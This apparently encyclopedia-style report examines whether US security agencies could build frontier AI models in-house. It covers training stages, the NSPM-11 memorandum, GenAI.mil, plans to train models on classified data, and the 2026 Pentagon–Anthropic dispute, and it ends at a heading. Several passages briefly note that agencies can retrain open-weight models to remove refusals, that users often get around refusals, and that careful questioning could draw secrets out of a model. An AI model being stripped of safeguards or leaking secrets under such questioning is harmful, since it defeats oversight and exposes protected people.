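# Frontier AI Models Built by National-Security Agencies: Feasibility, Safety and Oversight

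## What it means for a security agency to develop a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. Companies trained every publicly known frontier model, including OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Intelligence and defence agencies use these models heavily as customers of those companies.

Whether a security agency could train a frontier model itself, and how that would affect safety and accountability, became a practical question in the United States in 2026. Early that year, the Defense Department fell out with Anthropic over limits on the military use of Claude, while US forces were relying heavily on Claude for classified operations against Iran, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). On 5 June, President Trump issued the White House's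 *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI and lets them develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. The memorandum defines eleven terms but not "develop", which could cover anything from retraining a downloaded model over a weekend to founding a laboratory on the scale of OpenAI.

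### How a frontier model gets made

Developers start by collecting text, computer code and images, much of it from the internet. They remove duplicates and low-quality material, then split the text into tokens, which are words or short pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model predicts each next token, and after every batch a program slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more. For practical purposes the weights are the model, so anyone who has built, bought or stolen a copy of them can run the model with enough hardware.

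Training compute is the total arithmetic that all this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Engineers estimate it for pretraining with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The six breaks down into two operations per weight per token to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and roughly four more to work out how to adjust the weight. Take a model with 400 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens. The rule gives about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and 20,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 52 days to get through it. (Some models use only part of their weights for any given token, and then only that part counts.)

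A freshly pretrained model continues whatever text it receives, whether that is a poem or a bomb recipe. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant by training it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its own answers, and tasks whose results a computer can check. Most of what a model refuses to do enters the weights at this stage. Other refusals come from controls that developers and resellers put around the finished model, such as a system prompt (standing instructions that precede whatever the user types) or a classifier (a separate program that blocks certain requests or answers). Under a White House budget office memo on federal purchases, a vendor that did not build the model may have to reveal the "classifiers, system prompts, fine-tuning, content moderation and filters" it has added, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM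 rules* (2026). So when an agency's chatbot declines a request, the refusal may come from the developer, a reseller or the agency's own administrators, and the user usually can't tell which.

Developers test the model during and after training. They measure what it can do, check for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or pathogens, and try to provoke bad behaviour. Deployment means putting the weights on the computers that will run the model, connecting it to data and tools, and watching what happens.

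Security agencies often deploy models on classified networks, which carry secret information, are cut off from the public internet, and are open only to cleared staff and approved equipment. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "Impact Level". Level 5 is the highest authorisation for sensitive unclassified data (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*), so secret work needs something stricter. A company whose model runs on a disconnected network cannot monitor its use or release a fix overnight, the way it can on its own servers.

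### Five levels of in-house development

An agency can take over these stages one at a time, starting with deployment, the last stage, and working back towards pretraining. That gives five levels. The first two involve no government training, but agencies start there.

| Level | Who holds the weights | Who decides what the model refuses | Who can switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Using a company's service | The company, on its own servers | The company | The company, at any moment; the agency can only stop using it |
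| 2. Hosting the company's model on government-owned or government-approved machines | The company owns them; a copy sits on the approved machines, sometimes in a third firm's cloud | Mainly the company, within the contract | The agency or the cloud operator; the company can end support and updates |
| 3. Further training of a commercial or open-weight model on agency data | The agency, if the weights are open; otherwise the contract settles it | The agency, for whatever it retrains; the original developer's choices persist elsewhere | The agency, if it has its own copy |
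| 4. Pretraining from scratch in a state facility | The agency or its laboratory | The agency | The agency and the officials above it |
| 5. Taking over or merging company laboratories | The state | Whoever the state puts in charge | The same officials |

In-house development, in the full sense, means that an agency or a laboratory it owns trains the model and holds the weights. Pretraining a model in a state facility qualifies, as does taking over a laboratory, once the state owns it. If an agency further trains an existing model, only that last stage of training is in-house.

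People easily mistake hosting a model for owning it. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to deploy its models inside the Defense Department's classified network and built its own safeguards for the deployment, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026). The government owned the network, but OpenAI still had a large say in how the model would behave on it. Claude had been in use on classified systems since late 2024. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official interviewed in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, described it as closer to a chatbot than to an autonomous agent. She said it ran on top of existing software, in tightly controlled parts of the system, with no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

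It is harder to say who can cut off an agency's access to a model. NSPM-11 directs agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or alter a system they depend on. Hosting the model on disconnected machines helps, because the company cannot reach them. But the company can still stop supplying new versions, and a model that was at the frontier in spring may be well behind it by winter. The White House can also restrict access. In June 2026, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). An agency that trained its own model would not depend on Anthropic, but it would still answer to the White House.

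Labels are most misleading at the level of further training. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Z.ai did with GLM-5.2 in June 2026. An agency can copy such a model onto a classified network, train it on intelligence reports, and remove refusals it finds inconvenient, all with far less computing power than pretraining took. The agency also inherits whatever the original developer put in, including flaws it may not find. With a commercial model, the agency needs the developer's cooperation, and a "customised" version may involve no new training. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'* calls the military editions of ChatGPT and Grok custom variants. The Pentagon listed the ChatGPT edition's features as chat, files, projects and custom GPTs (chatbots with added instructions and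 documents), none of which requires changing the model's weights.

An agency that pretrains a model from scratch makes every decision without a company, so the model has no refusals that the agency did not choose. The result may not be a frontier model. A state laboratory could carry out every stage itself to train a small model on satellite images, so we can infer little about a model's capability from the fact that a government trained it. In a takeover, by contrast, the state would start with models already at the frontier and with the people who built them, if they stayed. Writers usually mean this level when they speak of a national project, a programme that puts a country's frontier AI development under government direction.

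### The American agencies

The names need a warning first. An executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they used to write "artificial intelligence". For now the order gives the new term the same meaning as the existing legal definition of AI, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* points out. An office with "super intelligence" in its title works on the same technology as before. (The Defense Department, likewise, now calls itself the Department of War, although a formal change of name needs an act of Congress.)

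The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own secret systems. It plays a leading part in a voluntary federal programme for testing companies' models, and a top official said that it wants access to all of them (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) runs human spies and writes analysis for the president. Its latest reorganisation suggests that it leans towards buying technology. Its new Office of Corporate Partnerships has already dealt with Amazon, Google, Dell and SpaceX (ExecutiveBiz, 2026, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*). Both agencies belong to the intelligence community, which the Director of National Intelligence coordinates.

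The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office leads the deployment of AI across the department. It houses the Maven Smart System, command software that Palantir built. The department renamed the office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026 but left its programmes unchanged, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026).

The Energy Department owns the national laboratories, including Los Alamos, where the first atomic bombs were designed. Universities and companies run most of these sites under contract. The laboratories have large supercomputers and long experience keeping nuclear secrets, so they are the obvious candidates for pretraining a model within government. NSPM-11 also gives the department a role in national-security AI through a programme called the Genesis Mission.

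The Commerce Department's AI testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now called CAISSI, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. It signs voluntary agreements with AI companies and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also heads a task force that includes testers from the Defense and Energy departments and the NSA, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Its published list of tasks concentrates on commercial and foreign systems and does not mention models that a US agency might train for itself, so the list would not clearly oblige the centre to test a frontier model pretrained by the Pentagon.

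### The statement of March 2026

The difference between hosting a model and pretraining one matters a great deal, as one unclear statement shows. In March 2026, as Anthropic's work with the Pentagon was ending, the Pentagon's AI chief Cameron Stanley told Bloomberg that the department was "actively pursuing multiple LLMs into the appropriate government-owned environments". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.) He added that engineering work had begun and that the models would be ready for use very soon.

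Stanley's statement seems to be missing a verb between "pursuing" and "into", and readers supplied their own. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) opened by saying the Pentagon was "working to develop alternatives" to Anthropic's tools, although its second paragraph described efforts to install a different language model. TechCrunch's headline also said the Pentagon was "developing alternatives". *The Pentagon is developing alternatives to Anthropic, report says*, from the aggregator Briefly, presented Stanley's words as evidence of a commitment to "developing independent AI capabilities rather than relying on external vendors", and put that interpretation inside the same quotation marks as the statement itself.

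Other journalists took the plainer meaning. Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*, understood Stanley to mean OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok. Heise's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready* also describes integrating other models, probably OpenAI's, even though translation into German and back had turned "engineering work" into "development work". In Stanley's sentence, "government-owned" describes the environments, and a model can be moved *into* an environment only if it already exists somewhere else. The mention of engineering doesn't imply training either, because installing a company's model also takes substantial work. Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, reported that OpenAI's product went through months of security testing before the Pentagon approved it even for unclassified use.

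The Pentagon went on to adopt other companies' models, which is consistent with hosting models rather than developing them. It had already started testing replacements at the beginning of March. According to The Star, 25 "power users" in five regional commands tested systems that included OpenAI's and Google's, on a platform separate from Maven. In May the department announced agreements with several more companies for AI on classified networks. On 31 August versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's chatbot portal. By then, about 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel were using the portal.

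The portal is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because officials had promised ChatGPT and Grok for GenAI.mil in December 2025, before the break with Anthropic, and the August approval covers only unclassified work. Stanley was talking about replacing Claude in live operations, which ran on classified systems. The May agreements more likely resulted from the work he described, but the public record does not show which models are now used in Claude's place on those systems.

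No press report or announcement from the autumn of 2026 appears to describe a language model that the Pentagon trained itself, though a secret project would leave little trace in such sources. The Pentagon's AI office has also disclosed less since it was renamed. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's website had cut its list of leaders to two people and that spokespersons would not confirm who runs Maven. Stanley said in November that the renamed office's mission is to harness "sovereign Super Intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. In this field, "sovereign" can mean either a model that the state has built or a company's model running on machines that the state controls.

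## What agencies may build and what they have built

In NSPM-11, the Trump White House lets security agencies build their own AI only as an exception. The general rule, in Section 2(b), is that agencies "shall adapt commercial or open-source AI technologies" from a range of suppliers. If a commercial product is unsuitable "due to security or mission limitations", an agency may use a customised version or "develop AI technologies internally". It must then share the result with other security agencies where possible.

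The exception has very few conditions. The memorandum does not define a security or mission limitation, name anyone who must approve a decision to build, or require the agency to tell the White House. It sets more procedural requirements for keeping a contractor whose conduct has repeatedly conflicted with the memorandum's policies. Under section 3(b), the agency needs a waiver, which can last no more than a year, and the head of the agency must report it in writing to two presidential advisers within 30 days.

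How often agencies could use the exception depends on what counts as a security limitation. On a narrow reading, it means a practical obstacle, such as a product that cannot run on a disconnected network. A broader reading would draw on section 2(c), which bans companies from disabling or secretly altering systems that agencies depend on. Agencies must enforce this ban "through contractual clauses or other means", and an agency that wanted its own laboratory could argue that owning the model is such a means. The narrow reading fits the rest of the text better, because section 2(a) calls for security staff to have the most advanced frontier models "without delay", and an agency that started pretraining today would not have one for a long time.

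The memorandum supports further training of an existing model (Level 3) more firmly than pretraining. Its general rule is to adapt commercial and open-source AI, and its exception also mentions customised AI, so an agency could retrain an open-weight model under either sentence. Only the phrase about developing technologies internally supports pretraining from scratch. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) describes the memorandum as directing agencies to accelerate AI adoption, which is a fair description of most of its text.

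### Computing sites, shared models and staff

Agencies that are allowed to build models also need somewhere to train them. Section 4(b) gave the president's science adviser and budget director 90 days to draw up a roadmap for providing every security agency with adequate access to advanced computing. They were to work with the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA. The roadmap should include new high-security AI computing facilities and a test range for national-security AI, if Congress provides the money.

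The wording leaves it unclear whether the new facilities would train models or only run them. They are to support "next-generation AI systems operating at scale", which sounds more like running models for many users, and the section never mentions training. Pretraining requires thousands of chips connected so closely that they work as one computer for weeks, whereas an operator can serve users with many smaller groups of chips that barely communicate with each other. A site designed only for serving could therefore be a poor place to pretrain a frontier model, though it might be adequate for retraining an open one.

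Section 4(f) gave agencies 120 days to start "joint AI data and model exchanges" for shared missions. These exchanges must work across several enclaves, which are networks that the government secures separately. This may be the most useful clause in the document for an agency that wants to develop models. The agency could use other agencies' data, and if one agency had already retrained a model to read intercepted radio traffic, the others would not have to repeat the work. But a model trained in one enclave may carry some of that enclave's secrets into another, which the separation is meant to prevent.

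Small Wars Journal (2026) judged that the roadmap and the exchanges would both need sustained funding and cooperation between agencies. Section 4(a) tells agencies to speed up purchasing and close the "capability gap" between the AI available to the public and the AI available to security staff. The journal read that phrase as a tacit admission that classification and procurement rules had left the military behind.

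Section 5 requires agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to recruit technical staff faster. The government's personnel office had 120 days to start setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government who would help when needed. Such a reserve suits an emergency or a difficult evaluation better than it suits building a model, which takes a team that stays together for months or years. The section also orders a training curriculum, which teaches staff to use AI systems and keep up with the frontier, not to develop models.

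Section 5(d) is less conspicuous but may do more to push agencies towards training. It directs them to prioritise research into making AI reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to change a system's internal workings so that it pursues chosen goals, which is close to a description of post-training. Researchers can study some of this through a chat window, but they need a model's weights to change its internal behaviour. An agency that took the clause seriously would probably end up retraining open-weight models, even if it never invoked the exception in section 2(b).

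Elsewhere the memorandum assumes that companies will keep building the most advanced models. Section 4(c) directs the security agencies to help willing companies protect their technology, for example by vetting personnel, sharing intelligence about threats and strengthening data centres. It singles out malicious distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers. The government would need such partnerships less if it expected to hold the leading models itself.

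### What the deadlines have produced

The President signed NSPM-11 on 5 June 2026. It set a 90-day deadline (3 September) for the computing roadmap, a policy on governing AI in national-security systems, an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and a classified annex. It set a 120-day deadline (3 October) for the data and model exchanges, the purchasing reforms and the reserve of experts.

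No public version of the computing roadmap appears to exist. Officials may still have written one, because the memorandum doesn't require them to publish it. A joint strategy on AI risk and a set of standard testing methods are both due for White House review by October, and the memorandum indicates that they are expected to be published, at least in part. If they never appear, that will be better evidence of delay than the lack of a public roadmap.

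The classified annex leaves a larger gap in the record. The memorandum describes the annex only as covering "sensitive national security issues". If the White House had ordered an agency to train its own model, the annex would be an obvious place for the order, and the public text would read the same. Funding is also uncertain, because the memorandum takes effect only as far as Congress funds it and gives no figure for a training programme.

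### The memorandum it replaced

NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which President Biden issued in October 2024. NSM-25 contained no rule that agencies should buy first and build only as an exception, but it started from a similar view. It noted that the shift to large language models had happened mostly outside government, and it asked agencies to work out what they could do better than industry and to use outside suppliers where appropriate.

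In practical terms, though, NSM-25 went further towards government training. It told the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence community to think about large-scale AI whenever they planned a computing site. Where appropriate, they were to build facilities "capable of harnessing frontier AI" for scientific research and intelligence analysis. It also ordered the Energy Department to start a pilot project within 180 days, which meant by 22 April 2025, on "federated AI and data sources for frontier AI-scale training, fine-tuning, and inference". (Fine-tuning is further training, and inference means running a finished model.)

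In federated training, each site trains a copy of the same model on its own data and sends only the changes to the weights to a coordinator, which combines them. This would suit agencies that are reluctant to pool their secrets, because the data stays at each site. However, the sites must exchange enormous files, which slows training, and the weight changes can themselves reveal something about the data. The pilot was to evaluate the method's performance and efficiency, and did not require anyone to produce a model.

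Another clause of NSM-25 called for joint "research, development, and procurement" of general-purpose AI, so that several agencies could share the same systems. The memorandum also implied that government-built models already existed or soon would. It told the Energy Department to build secure facilities for nuclear-risk tests of "United States Government, open-weight, and proprietary" models. Agencies that developed certain models on biological or chemical data were to follow safety guidance from the AI Safety Institute, but this requirement covered only models released to the public and did not apply to secret ones.

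NSM-25, the older memorandum, defined a frontier AI model as a general-purpose system near the cutting edge, judged by public benchmarks or similar tests. NSPM-11 uses the phrase "frontier models" without defining it. An agency that wanted to build one would find clearer permission in NSPM-11 but more practical help in NSM-25. Neither memorandum's public text orders any agency to pretrain a frontier model, but both have classified annexes.

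### GenAI.mil

The AI system that most American defence staff see is GenAI.mil, which runs on commercial models. In July 2025 the Pentagon made awards to Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to help it develop AI workflows for important national-security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The portal opened that December with Google's Gemini, and officials said Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow. Vincent reported that the dispute with Anthropic then ended the plan to add Claude.

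GenAI.mil belongs at Level 2. Companies supply the models, which run in an environment the Pentagon has approved for sensitive unclassified data, and nothing public suggests that the department holds the weights or changes them. Staff use ChatGPT for document-heavy work such as planning, policy and logistics. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's product keeps the department's data within its own environment and does not use them to train models. This protects the data, but it also means that staff's daily use of ChatGPT does not give OpenAI or the Pentagon a better model for defence work.

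The portal also shows that providing a frontier model can fall far short of providing a useful tool. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a US official who pays for Claude privately and said that 20 minutes at home was enough for work that would take four hours on government systems. The official complained that other software could not connect to GenAI.mil, that it did not work inside the official's inbox, and that there was no way to build agents (programs in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself). The official did not blame the portal's models.

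This is one person's estimate, and the complaint about agents seems to conflict with the caption of the article's lead photo, which describes a GenAI.mil team teaching sailors in Hawaii to build AI agents in July 2026. Perhaps only some users had the feature, or the official meant a more capable kind of agent. Either way, the missing features are ordinary software, and training a model in-house would not provide any of them.

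### Models on classified networks

The Pentagon also uses commercial models for secret work. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in May 2026 it reached agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which are above GenAI.mil's level. Some of these companies train frontier models and others are known mainly for chips or cloud computing, a mix one would expect if the department were assembling a hosting service.

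Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the department's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September, and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either, which suggests that ChatGPT and Grok were among the replacements. Michael was defending his own decision, so his account of users' preferences deserves some caution, but he had little reason to misstate which products they were using.

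Michael said the mistake was to rely on a single model, and that this would have been a mistake even without the dispute because the model might have fallen behind. His remedy was to have several suppliers. In March he had told Breaking Defense (2026) that workflows were very similar from one model to another, so he expected little disruption from switching. If he is right, an agency can protect itself against an uncooperative company far more cheaply by hosting models from three rival companies than by training its own. However, several companies might insist on the same limits, which would weaken that protection.

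Other companies make money by connecting models to government data. One is Ask Sage, whose platform thousands of Defense Department teams use. Its founder, Nicolas Chaillan, told Fortune (2026) in April that this was "probably a $2 billion market", though he has a commercial interest in a high estimate. The existence of such a market suggests that agencies buy even the software around the model, which they could build far more easily than the model itself.

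### The CIA's systems

In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, disclosed that the agency had produced an intelligence report written entirely by AI. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) called it the first of its kind. The CIA and Britain's MI6 had both been using AI since at least 2024. Ellis predicted that within two years every platform the CIA's analysts use would have "AI co-workers" built in.

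The account does not name the model that wrote the report, so it is impossible to assign a level. It could have been a commercial model on a classified network or an open-weight model that the CIA had retrained. The achievement concerns how the agency uses AI, and an agency can automate much of its work with somebody else's model. Outsiders cannot infer who trained the system, or how good the report was, from the fact that AI produced one report without a human writer.

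The CIA also has a repository of models, but for a similar reason this is weak evidence that the agency develops its own. A repository lets staff find and reuse models, which could come from anywhere. To learn whether the agency trains its own, one would need to know where each model originated and who last changed its weights.

### Training models on secrets

The most ambitious American plan on the public record would move the Pentagon to Level 3, although companies would do the training. MIT Technology Review, citing an unnamed US defence official, reported that the department was preparing secure sites where firms such as OpenAI and xAI could train military versions of their models, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Earlier arrangements of this kind covered only older image-recognition models and data that anyone could buy.

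Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would go into an accredited data centre that also held the classified data. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. Before using classified data, the department intended to test how well models performed with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images. No public account appears to show that training on classified data has begun.

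Language models on classified networks can already process secret documents without any change to their weights. When an analyst asks a question, other software finds the relevant reports and gives the model their text along with the question. Because the reports stay in a database, that software can check the analyst's clearance before fetching anything. Training a model on the reports would instead spread what it learned across billions of weights, leaving no separate file to which an administrator could restrict access.

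Anyone who used the trained model would be using all of those numbers, so an analyst cleared for one operation might, by accident or by careful questioning, obtain the name of a source in another. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari* cites experts who worry about this kind of exposure inside the department. A leak to the internet or to the AI companies is less likely, because the systems have no internet connection. NSM-25 listed the same danger in 2024 as "data spillage", including when someone runs a model trained on classified data on a network not cleared for such data.

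The department could limit the danger in a few ways, each with a drawback. It could train a separate model for every group of people with the same access, which would multiply the work and leave each model with less training data. It could restrict a single model to people cleared for everything in the training data, but few would qualify. It could also teach the model to refuse certain questions, although users have often found ways around refusals. These problems complicate NSPM-11's plan to exchange models between enclaves, because the models most useful to other agencies may be the hardest to share.

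Computing power is not the obstacle. Suppose the Pentagon wanted to train the 400-billion-weight model from the earlier example once on half a million reports averaging 2,000 tokens each, or a billion tokens in all. The same rule of thumb gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹, or 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is one fifteen-thousandth of what the model's pretraining took. A hundred chips running at the same speed as before would finish in about 17 hours. Real projects make several attempts and add other kinds of training, but even a hundred times as much work would take less than 1 percent of the computing used in pretraining.

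It is harder to say whether the training would be worth the risk. A model trained on years of military reports should be better at handling their abbreviations, formats and phrasing. For individual facts, looking up the documents often works just as well and keeps them secure. The planned trial could show whether training improves performance on satellite images, but it would provide much less evidence on whether a model trained on written reports reveals the names in them.

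The plan also shows that a custom military model is not necessarily an in-house one. The reporting makes clear who owns the data, but not who would own the retrained weights, whether the company could use any improvements elsewhere, or who would decide what the model refuses. If the company kept those powers, the Pentagon would still depend on it after training its model on Pentagon secrets. NSPM-11 bans companies from disabling or secretly altering systems, which gives the Pentagon a reason to bargain for the weights, but it does not require the Pentagon to own them.

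### Agency models beyond these cases

People often cite several other models and institutions as evidence that governments already build their own models. The available accounts support only an outline of these, and the details are provisional.

The most important case concerns Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence service. In March 2025 journalists reported that it had used intercepted Palestinian communications to train a language model. The unit had a reason to train the model itself, since no company has a comparable collection of private conversations. Such data is also the most troubling kind to train on, because the people recorded did not agree to it and a model can reproduce fragments of what it learned. The project belongs at Level 3 if the unit started from an existing model and at Level 4 if it started from scratch, although a model built for one language and one kind of intelligence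 could still be far from the general-purpose frontier.

Chinese military researchers have adapted open-weight models, which is the simplest form of Level 3. This is the easiest way for a foreign military to get a customised model, and a licence that forbids military use cannot prevent it. However, a published research project may be an experiment that soldiers never use.

Singapore's Home Team, the group of agencies that includes the police and immigration service, has a model called Phoenix. France has set up a defence AI agency, AMIAD, which gives its armed forces their own developers. Both examples suggest that smaller states want more control than an ordinary subscription offers. But a state can have its own model or AI agency and still rely on a company for pretraining, so neither example alone shows how much of the development the state does itself.

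In the United States, before the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, the Air Force had a chatbot called NIPRGPT, named after the military's unclassified network, NIPRNet. The military can host a chatbot on its own network without training the model. AuroraGPT, at the Energy Department's Argonne National Laboratory, is a better candidate for in-house development because it aims to train language models for science on a government supercomputer. However, it is a research project, not a security agency's frontier model.

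### How far these systems are from the frontier

The strongest evidence indicates that American security agencies have reached Level 2 and have a plan for Level 3. The provisional cases suggest that other states' militaries have reached Level 3 and that a government laboratory can attempt Level 4 on a modest scale. Unit 8200 may be the only intelligence service publicly reported to have reached Level 4, but that depends on what model, if any, it started from. None of these accounts describes an agency pretraining a model that ranked among the best general-purpose models of its day.

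Hosted models can be much closer to the frontier, though they may arrive late. ChatGPT and Grok reached GenAI.mil more than eight months after officials had promised them. New leading models appear every few months, so a lag that long matters, but the agency can end it by approving a newer version. An agency that retrains a model has a harder problem, because each time a better base model comes out, it must either repeat the work or keep using the old one.

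All of this evidence is public, and security agencies keep most of their work secret. By the arithmetic above, an agency could retrain a large open-weight model over a weekend on a hundred chips, in a building it already owns, with a handful of staff. Nobody outside would notice, so the lack of reports is almost no evidence that agencies haven't done this, and it would be surprising if no American intelligence agency had tried. Pretraining a frontier model would take thousands of times as much computing and many more people, which would be much harder to hide, so the lack of reports is stronger evidence that no agency has done it.

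## The 2026 dispute over commercial models and the case for building in-house

American security agencies get their frontier models from companies, and in 2026 one of those companies refused a Pentagon request. The dispute that followed is the best test so far of what an agency risks by depending on a supplier.

Relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic were good until late 2025. Judge Rita Lin set out the history as undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). From March 2025 the Pentagon had Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic made for national-security customers and delivered through partner companies. The department vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret projects, and in July 2025 it gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

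Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than its terms for the public. By January 2026 the military terms allowed agencies to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting a machine choose and attack targets without a human decision.

### "All lawful uses"

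In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract under which the department buys AI include an "any lawful use" clause.

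Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the two limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He objected to autonomous warfare because Anthropic's testing had convinced him that Claude could not do the job reliably, and a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address some of what AI makes possible. For example, an agency may lawfully hold millions of records that its staff could never read, but a model can read them all. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it found these terms unacceptable.

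Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Officials objected instead to a company having the final say. Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders on 24 February that their concerns were "understandable", but that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department.

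Michael later made a more specific complaint to the court, declaring that Anthropic's leaders said at a 4 December meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If they did propose this, the fear of a veto was reasonable, because a commander under attack may have no time to call a supplier. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond the usage policy.

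Distrust also grew after an Anthropic executive, speaking with one of the Pentagon's software vendors during an active military operation, questioned the use of Claude. The court record doesn't show which operation this was or what worried the executive, and Amodei told the department before the break that Anthropic had no objection to that use. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian report that cites Al Jazeera, US forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Nothing in the court record ties the executive's remark to that raid.

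### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it still refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply. He was threatening to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential to it. Amodei answered on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

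At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law supported that ban.

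Michael gave the formal justification in a four-page memo on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and he cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On the morning of 4 March, Michael sent Amodei a new draft of the contract with the comment "I think we are very close here".

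The Pentagon already had another supplier. OpenAI announced its agreement for classified networks within hours of the ban, and the May agreements added more companies, including SpaceX, whose AI arm makes Grok. OpenAI had kept some safeguards of its own, which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. OpenAI had just taken his customer, so his judgment should be discounted somewhat. But the OpenAI deal suggests that the Pentagon could tolerate a supplier's safeguards in some form. It may have objected less to technical controls than to a contract that named forbidden uses.

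### Mythos

The government still wanted Anthropic's newest models. On 7 April, having already briefed senior officials at several agencies, Anthropic announced that it would release its Mythos model to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Within weeks, according to press reports that Judge Lin cited, the NSA and NASA had begun deploying Mythos and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it.

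The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department was using a model from a company that its own head had declared a national-security risk. In May, Michael explained this by calling Mythos "a separate national security moment" because it was particularly good at finding and repairing software flaws, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). His explanation is hard to reconcile with his memo, because a supplier that might sabotage a chatbot would be at least as dangerous when supplying a tool for finding weaknesses in the government's own networks.

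DiMolfetta reported that White House limits in June cut parts of the NSA off from a later model, Mythos 5. The limits may have reflected worry about the model's hacking ability or the quarrel with Anthropic, but either way the agency's own government made the decision.

### Two courts and two laws

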